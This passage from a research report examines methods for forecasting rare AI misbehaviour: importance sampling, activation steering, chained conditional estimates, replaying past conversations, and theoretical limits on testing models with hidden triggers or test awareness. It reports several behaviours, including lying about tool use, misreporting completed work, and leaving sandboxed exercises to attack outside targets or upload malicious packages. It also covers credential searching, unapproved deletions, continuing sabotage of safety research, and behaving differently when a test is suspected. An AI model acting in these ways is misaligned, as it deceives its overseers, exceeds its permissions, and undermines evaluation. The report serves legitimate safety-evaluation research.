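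Another method recorded the network's internal state on ordinary inputs instead of searching for bad ones. It split each state into two parts, one of which pointed towards the target token. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned $n$ recorded states into $n^2$ artificial ones, and counted how many of these would produce the target. Combining the parts this way is valid only if they vary independently. The method was less accurate than importance sampling, but more accurate than fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one.

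Wu and Hilton still saw promise in methods that don't need to find a failure. They imagined a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Importance sampling would fail here because it is practically impossible to find an input that gives one particular code, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

All these methods except the bell curve need the model's weights, and the importance-sampling ones also need an exact formula for the probability of each input, which real chatbot traffic lacks. Wu and Hilton note that single tokens are unrealistic targets, because a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

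### Steering the model towards failure

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made the second sampler by altering the model. They recorded the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, averaged each set, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs, a technique called *activation steering*, makes harmful answers more likely.

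A strongly steered model can give answers that the original almost never would, and it can make some of the original's answers rare. Two changes to the sampler reduced this problem. It could mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's at each token, and it could switch entirely to the original after a certain number of tokens. If the mix is half and half and the steered model is used for only the first 10 tokens, no answer can have a weight above $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If it were used for all 200 tokens of an answer, the limit would be $2^{200}$, which is too high to be useful.

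On the 313 harmful requests, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for much rarer answers. For one request they estimated a probability of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, which ordinary sampling could not have confirmed.

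Another model then reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. For another, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from zero to 14%. An accurate $p(x)$ for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a harmful answer even when the same request is worded differently.

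This is why estimates for single prompts have to be combined into a forecast over many prompts. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of the reworded requests and used them to predict the worst of the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had some of its 25 versions in both sets. The test shows that the method can predict behaviour on new wordings of familiar requests, in a set only about twice as large as the one measured.

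Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's service. Another way to build a sampler is to train one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a language model as the second sampler, balancing more frequent failures against unstable importance weights. They evaluated it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, in models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

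### A chain of less rare events

A tester without the weights can break one rare event into a series of more common ones. If an answer of at least 20,000 tokens is very rare, one can ask how often an answer reaches 1,000 tokens, how often those that reach 1,000 also reach 5,000, and so on. For events $F_1, \ldots, F_m$, each contained in the one before,

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

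Three conditional probabilities of 10% multiply to 1 in 1,000, and each is easy to estimate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a method called RareTrap on this formula in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It generates each prompt by drawing 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converting them into 40 tokens with the help of a small language model. Changing the numbers slightly gives a new prompt related to the old one.

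Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning effort set to high, went as follows:

1. They ran 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those answers, they made small random changes, rejecting any that brought the answer below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 cases. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens.
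3. They repeated this from the new top tenth, and the next cutoff was 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would be expected to find about one such answer in that many. The average estimates from RareTrap and plain sampling agreed in the four other cases where the researchers compared them, and the researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases covered.

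These figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because no user writes prompts this way. They also depend heavily on the small model that helps to generate the prompts. The estimated chance that Nemotron-Nano-9B would write a 20,000-token answer was 55% with one small model and 0.9% with another. Using the same small model throughout does allow comparisons, and with the same prompts, the chance for eight open models ranged from 0.4% to 100%. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough without the chain.

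RareTrap also needs a severity score that rises gradually towards the failure. Answer length is ideal, but deleting a customer's records may have no milder version. A chain that starts from slightly careless database commands would lead to the deletion only if the two have a common cause.

The methods differ in what they estimate as well as in the access they need:

| Method | What it estimates | Access to the model |
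|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Risk over many inputs, from a smaller test | Token probabilities, or many answers to each input |
| Wu and Hilton | Chance that a random input produces a given token | Weights |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance that one prompt produces a harmful answer | Weights |
| Eshra and colleagues | Chance that an artificial prompt produces an extreme answer | Prompts and answers only |

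### Whether to err high or low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on Wu and Hilton's small models. It also uses a chain of conditional probabilities, but changes the network's internal state instead of the prompt. They found that the methods that search for inputs often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because they never found an input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

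The method that recombines internal states never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which of these two is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

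$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. The method that overestimates did better under this score. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. They suggest that someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures may prefer estimates that tend to be too high, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may prefer the less biased ones. They needed the true probabilities from Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs to make this comparison, and that many runs is feasible only because the models are tiny.

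## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

Most of the experiments on rare behaviour used artificial prompts. A developer about to replace one chatbot with another has a better source of inputs in the log of what people typed to the old one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use such a log in a method they call *deployment simulation*. They take conversations from the log, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. The share of new replies that show a target behaviour is their forecast of how often the behaviour will occur after release.

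### From old conversations to a forecast

Call the new model X and the model already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have X write the next reply, using software as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
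4. Fix a grader for each behaviour on the list and record the share of replies it flags. This share, written $r(X \to Y)$, is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on X's real conversations to get the actual rate, $r(X)$.

If the developer changed a grader between the last two steps, the rate could change for reasons unrelated to the model. If the graders stay the same, both rates contain roughly the same labelling errors. A grader that misses half of the real cases will probably also miss about half in the simulation, so the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are about half the true rate.

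X writes only the last reply in each conversation. Y wrote any earlier replies, so the method doesn't show how a conversation would develop if X had taken part from the start. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in text before they answer. About 700,000 of their 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. They excluded business customers, API requests, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic. Eleven of the 20 target behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine were kinds of deception or evasion,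 such as claiming to work in the background.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The *previous-rate baseline* predicts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one did. The other baseline uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Models misbehave far more often on this test than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, while the graders flagged harassment in only 0.063% of its real replies. To turn test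 results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a separate line for each behaviour, relating the logarithm of the test rate to the logarithm of the rate in ordinary use for the three earlier models.

### Good directions, high correlation and no overall advantage

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
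|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's most accurate forecast was of how often the model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed the increase.

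Across all 20 behaviours and three forecast releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds because the rates range from a few to several hundred per 100,000, so any forecast that ranks fabricated facts well above extremism will correlate strongly with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the simulation's forecasts. For GPT-5.4, repeating the previous model's rates also has a median error of about 1.5-fold.

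The simulation looks much better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. In the content categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content, which no model produced in response to those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 out of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

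The previous-rate baseline always predicts no change, so it can't predict a direction. The 92% therefore doesn't show whether the simulation gives better rates than the baseline. Direction is also easier to predict than the rate itself. Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates for the new and old models, so a bias that affects both largely cancels out. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 while the real one rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the simulation got the direction right even though both of its figures were too low.

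When the researchers compared the forecast rates themselves, the simulation was closer than the previous-rate baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on the average score they had registered. Leaving out just one behaviour, fabricated facts, would put the simulation ahead on that score. But the registered hypothesis was that the simulation would be better overall, and the data did not support it.

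The simulation was more accurate than the previous-rate forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This pattern is partly built into the comparison, because the previous-rate forecast's error is equal to the size of the change and so grows with it. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change by that much.

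So all three results can be true. The rates of most behaviours differ much more from one another than they do between successive models, so the correlation is high for both methods. The simulation detects many of the large changes, but it adds errors to the forecasts for behaviours whose rates barely change. A developer might try to combine the methods by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. For harassment, the simulated rate went from 37.6 to 36.5, so this gives $56.0 \times 36.5/37.6 \approx 54$, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. Over the nine content categories with published figures, however, this would have reduced the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold.

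The simulation also beat the rates derived from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 content categories. If the two methods were equally good, an average lead this large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory. Before the correction, the simulation had won in 8 of the 9 categories.

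The baseline was fragile because it fitted a line with two adjustable numbers to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the test, so the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation forecast 12.0. Three categories like this one account for nearly all of the simulation's advantage over the baseline.

### The calculator-hacking miss

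In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would be six times rarer than with GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would also have been wrong, but by a factor of 3 rather than 21.

Chance can't explain the prediction error. In a simulation of about 200,000 conversations, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies, and the exact 95% interval for a count of three has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000. Either the conversations had changed between the two models, or the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use.

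To separate these explanations, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how faithful the test environment is. The two errors can offset each other. If the changed conversations reduce a forecast to half its correct value and the test environment multiplies it by 1.8, the forecast is only 10% too low.

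For the worst forecasts, the environment mattered much more. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment must therefore have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking was probably especially vulnerable because it depends on how the model can use one particular tool.

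This is encouraging because developers can improve their own software but can't control what users type. They can also check for the problem before a release by having the old model answer its own past conversations and comparing the simulated rates with its real ones. If the rates for a behaviour differ greatly, developers have little reason to trust the new model's forecast for that behaviour.

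The effect of changed conversations may not stay small, though. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products with similar users. If a new model can do something that the old one couldn't, such as make payments, few people will have asked the old one to do it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

Rates also varied from week to week for a single model. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while they were in use. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that sampling the most recent ones might have been better. A forecaster who uses the previous-rate baseline also has to decide which weeks of the old model's record to count.

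### Agents and simulated tools

A coding agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program, and many of them depend on files and outside services that have changed since the original task. Restoring all of these to their earlier state is often impractical. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

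Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four sources of information:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical call could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

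The original record can also be used to reproduce connection failures and other faults, which is useful because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The record helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, because it then has no responses for many of the model's tool calls.

They tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. A language model saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one, and judged which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time.

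The result depends on how good the judge is, as with the distinguishers that Dwork and colleagues describe. The judge here used GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

The judge's score is also a poor measure of how well the simulation reproduces rare misbehaviour. Suppose the real agent deletes something important in 1 task out of 1,000 and the simulated agent never does. The overall score would hardly change, but the forecast for deletions would be useless. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour directly is a better test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, the rates were only just within the error bars of the real ones.

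Simulated tools also let outside testers study actions that would be harmful on real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises and used other language models to simulate all the tools. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute designed these scenarios to resemble known incidents, so neither figure predicts how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Astra also noticed some inaccuracies in the simulation, and it isn't clear how much this affected its behaviour.

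### Forecasts without the company's data

OpenAI's logs are private, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tested whether a public dataset could replace the logs. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

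Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use such forecasts to tell common faults from uncommon ones, but not to detect a modest change between two models.

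These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. One reason may be that WildChat's users were talking to earlier versions of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well. They also have no comparable test for coding agents, whose tasks need tools and files that a public chat log doesn't contain.

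Outsiders also usually can't read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues' graders read it when checking for deception, but not when checking for disallowed content. Some behaviours are defined partly by the reasoning. A reply counts as "fabricated facts" if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't, and a grader that sees only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. Without the reasoning, the average error of the WildChat forecasts for deception and similar behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference was not statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues expect it to depend on the behaviour.

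Even OpenAI can rely on the reasoning only while it reveals the model's intentions, so its graders could miss more if future models' reasoning reveals less.

### New and very rare misbehaviour

Forecasting a rate requires knowing what to count, so the third step searches for behaviours that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues report that this search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, if they had been running it then. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and it was a fairly easy test because it was very common in that model. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits their registered hypothesis that none would reach the threshold of about 0.003%.

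The threshold comes from the sample size. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. For up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. The calculation assumes that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least 10 times.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers tested a monitor for coding agents, which rates severity from 0 to 4, by removing the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from its instructions. Of the cases that had received a 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many examples of a kind that the instructions didn't mention. A different system searched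 the ChatGPT conversations, but the same weakness could affect any search that relies on a model's judgement of what is serious.

Rare behaviour may not appear in the simulation. OpenAI puts the method's practical limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

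The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favours conversations more likely to lead to failures. This sampling wouldn't help predict a failure that depends on a new ability if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use that ability.

### Forecasts for later models

Williams and colleagues wrote in a forum post about the method that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". OpenAI has published forecasts for several later models, but checking them has been difficult.

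In April 2026, OpenAI forecast rates for GPT-5.5 from conversations with GPT-5.4. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. For instance, it suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had led the grader to flag fabricated facts too often. OpenAI did not score these forecasts in its next report, in July. It said it had changed the simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the earlier predictions.

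Such changes can have a large effect, as the harassment forecasts show. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000 conversation turns, and the July forecast for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6. But the July report found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models, which suggests that most of this more than sixfold drop came from the new measurement procedure. Comparing the two published forecasts directly would therefore probably overstate any improvement.

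The July report checked the simulation on the old model by having GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behaviours. This check measures only how closely the simulated environment matched the real one, so the actual forecasts could have larger errors.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many behaviours. With 20 behaviours, this threshold would produce up to two significant results on average even if nothing had changed.

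One forecast in the July report can be roughly checked against real use. The simulation of employees' coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the prediction easier than one based entirely on the old model's record.

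In September, OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the runs are treated as independent, the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% once chance is allowed for. Astra searched for login credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although most other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

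## When behaviour in use differs from behaviour on record

Even in a replay of real work, a model can behave differently than it did originally if it recognises the replay as a possible test. A difference between the cases on record and the cases a forecaster wants to predict is called a *distribution shift*. It can arise because users and their tasks change, because the system gains new tools or abilities, because developers train against the failures they measure, or because the system reacts to being tested. Collecting more cases of the kind already on record does not correct for any of these changes.

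### Changes in users, tools and training

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on little snow and whose owner lives where it snows. Suppose the car crashes on 1 dry trip in 100,000 and 1 snowy trip in 1,000. If 1% of the test trips were snowy, the crash rate in tests was about 1 in 50,000. An owner who drives in snow on 90% of trips faces a rate of about 1 in 1,100, 45 times as high. A tester who had counted snowy trips separately could correct for this by reweighting the results to match the owner's trips. It is harder to know what to count separately for a chatbot. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the things that change what people type. A privacy update can also matter, because it changes which conversations the developer may study.

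Reweighting can't help when the record contains no cases of the new kind. In one of Anthropic's security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated company on a closed network. At its 30th action, it used credentials it had found to reach the real internet, and by its 69th it had decided to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. A forecaster could have learned nothing about this behaviour from a thousand clean runs on a properly closed network, because the model couldn't have uploaded anything there.

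*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, works out how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about what it will do in a new situation, assuming only that the agent is competent. Its past choices put bounds on how much better it expects one action to be than another. If the bounds show that it must expect some action to be worse than an alternative, a forecaster can predict that it won't take that action. Otherwise, the forecaster can't rule out any action. For example, an agent may always have asked for approval because it cares about approval or because it had no other way to finish the task. Once a new tool lets it skip the request, its past requests don't settle what it will do.

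Training against measured failures can make a system's record look better than the system is. Suppose a model has two kinds of fault, each in 0.1% of cases, and the developer's test detects only one of them. Training then removes 90% of the faults the test detects and 10% of the others. The measured rate falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the total rate only halves, from 0.2% to 0.1%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes "Goodharting" among the risks it considers.

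Anthropic's response to the Mythos 5 incident could produce this problem. Its release tests now include a security exercise with no permitted solution. The company also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure. If a later model does well on the new test, it may have become more cautious in general or only learned to stop when a task looks impossible.

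A measure that nobody has trained against is better evidence. After the incident, Anthropic built an evaluation of *biased reasoning*, in which a model argues its way to a convenient conclusion. Scores range from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely when it trained the newer models, so the improvement is unlikely to come from training aimed at the score. Future scores will be weaker evidence if Anthropic uses them to choose its training methods.

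### A limit on what random tests can reveal

Srivastava's theorem describes a model that behaves badly when its input has some particular feature, called a trigger. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs with the trigger and $\delta$ the share of real inputs with it. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. However cleverly a tester estimates the average harm in use from $m$ random tests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

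$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test input in 10,000 but 1 real input in 10. Suppose also that the model fails every time the trigger appears and never otherwise, so $L = 1$. With 1,000 tests, the bound is $0.025 \times 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.023. So in the worst case, the forecast of the failure rate will be wrong by at least about 2.3 percentage points on average.

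The proof compares two models. One never fails, and the other fails on the trigger but otherwise behaves identically. Their true failure rates in use are 0 and 10%. The 1,000 tests have a 90.5% chance of containing no trigger, and then the tester has no way to tell the models apart and must give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is 10 points too low for the bad model, and an estimate of 5% is 5 points off for each. Whatever the estimate, the two errors add up to at least 10 points. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least $0.905 \times 5$, or 4.5 points. (Srivastava's general proof is looser and gives half of this.)

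By the rule of three, about 30,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. But a tester who sees the failure once in 30,000 tests still doesn't know that a tenth of real inputs will cause it. The theorem doesn't address this problem, because it assumes the tester knows in advance how often each of the two models would fail in use.

Testers can do better by choosing each input in light of earlier answers. In the experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, where a model wrote vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, a tester who thought of changing the year would have needed only a few prompts. Srivastava shows that a hard case remains. If a random-looking function scatters the trigger over a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible inputs, every input the tester can choose has the same small chance of containing it. But a trigger scattered like this is also rare in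 real use, so the bound falls to

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

With the same numbers this is about 0.00002, a thousand times smaller than the bound for random tests. A trigger can be common in use and still almost impossible to find by searching only if somebody hides it. Srivastava's construction uses a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can put a trigger into every real input, while a tester without it will almost certainly never find one. This models sabotage, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a hidden trigger by accident.

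Another option is a *probe*, a program that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the trigger is present. The correction for a grader's mistakes works for a probe too. If the probe has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 29,000 real inputs are enough to estimate $\delta$ to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But a tester with that many real inputs could instead run the model on them and count the failures. A probe is most useful when failures are hard to see in the output, such as a subtle flaw in a long program. Somebody must first build the probe without knowing what the trigger is. Srivastava's guarantee for estimating the total harm this way fails for rare triggers, because the formula that corrects the harm estimates is exact only if the probe flags half of all inputs.

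Srivastava acknowledges that a worst-case theorem does not show that models with hidden triggers are common. The two models in the proof behave identically on every input without the trigger, whereas real faults usually also appear in milder forms on other inputs. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had seen Claude Mythos Preview search for users' credentials without permission and had reported other reckless behaviour. The forecasts from replayed conversations also had a median error of about 1.5-fold, which would be hard to explain if hidden triggers caused most failures. These are good reasons to expect tests to work for common faults in familiar products. They are weaker reasons when tests almost always lack some feature that real use almost always has, such as not looking like a test.

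### How well models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in ordinary tests and in real conversations, then asked a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 which were which. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of test transcripts as tests, depending on the category of test, and 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

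The detector classifies about 95% of real conversations as real, but at most 1.1% of test transcripts, or about 11 in 1,000. Suppose a model had a fault that appeared in 1% of the conversations classified as real and in none of the others. The fault would have about a 10% chance of appearing in those 11 transcripts, but it would appear in about 9,500 of a million real conversations.

The detector measures what a model can recognise when someone asks. Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 raised the subject itself in its reasoning. They counted statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and separately counted "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its overseers would judge it:

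| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% or more | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about the oversight process | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The model stated its suspicion in far fewer transcripts than the detector could identify. In the others, the model may not have been suspicious, or its suspicion may have influenced it without appearing in the text. In simulated deployments, all three figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations, which is one of the best arguments for replaying real prompts.

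### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. If $a$ is the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test, and its failure rates are $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it doesn't, then

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, and fails in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 5% of all others. The measured failure rate is 1.4%, but the rate in real use will be close to 5%. If the two failure rates are swapped, the measured rate is 4.6% and the rate in use is close to 1%. A forecaster therefore has to know whether recognising a test raises or lowers the failure rate, as well as by how much.

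To measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour, it is better to change only the cues that suggest a test than to sort transcripts by whether the model mentioned one. An artificial scenario might provoke both suspicion and bad behaviour, and then the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects their behaviour, at least for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of the model's behavioural audits. In 43% of them, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 32% for Opus 5. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or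 more harmful, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure is a reason to doubt the audit's results but can't be used to correct them.

The same uncertainty affects results that look good. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research and found no unprompted sabotage. When it put them in situations where sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be more trustworthy than the others or better at recognising the test, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

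### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

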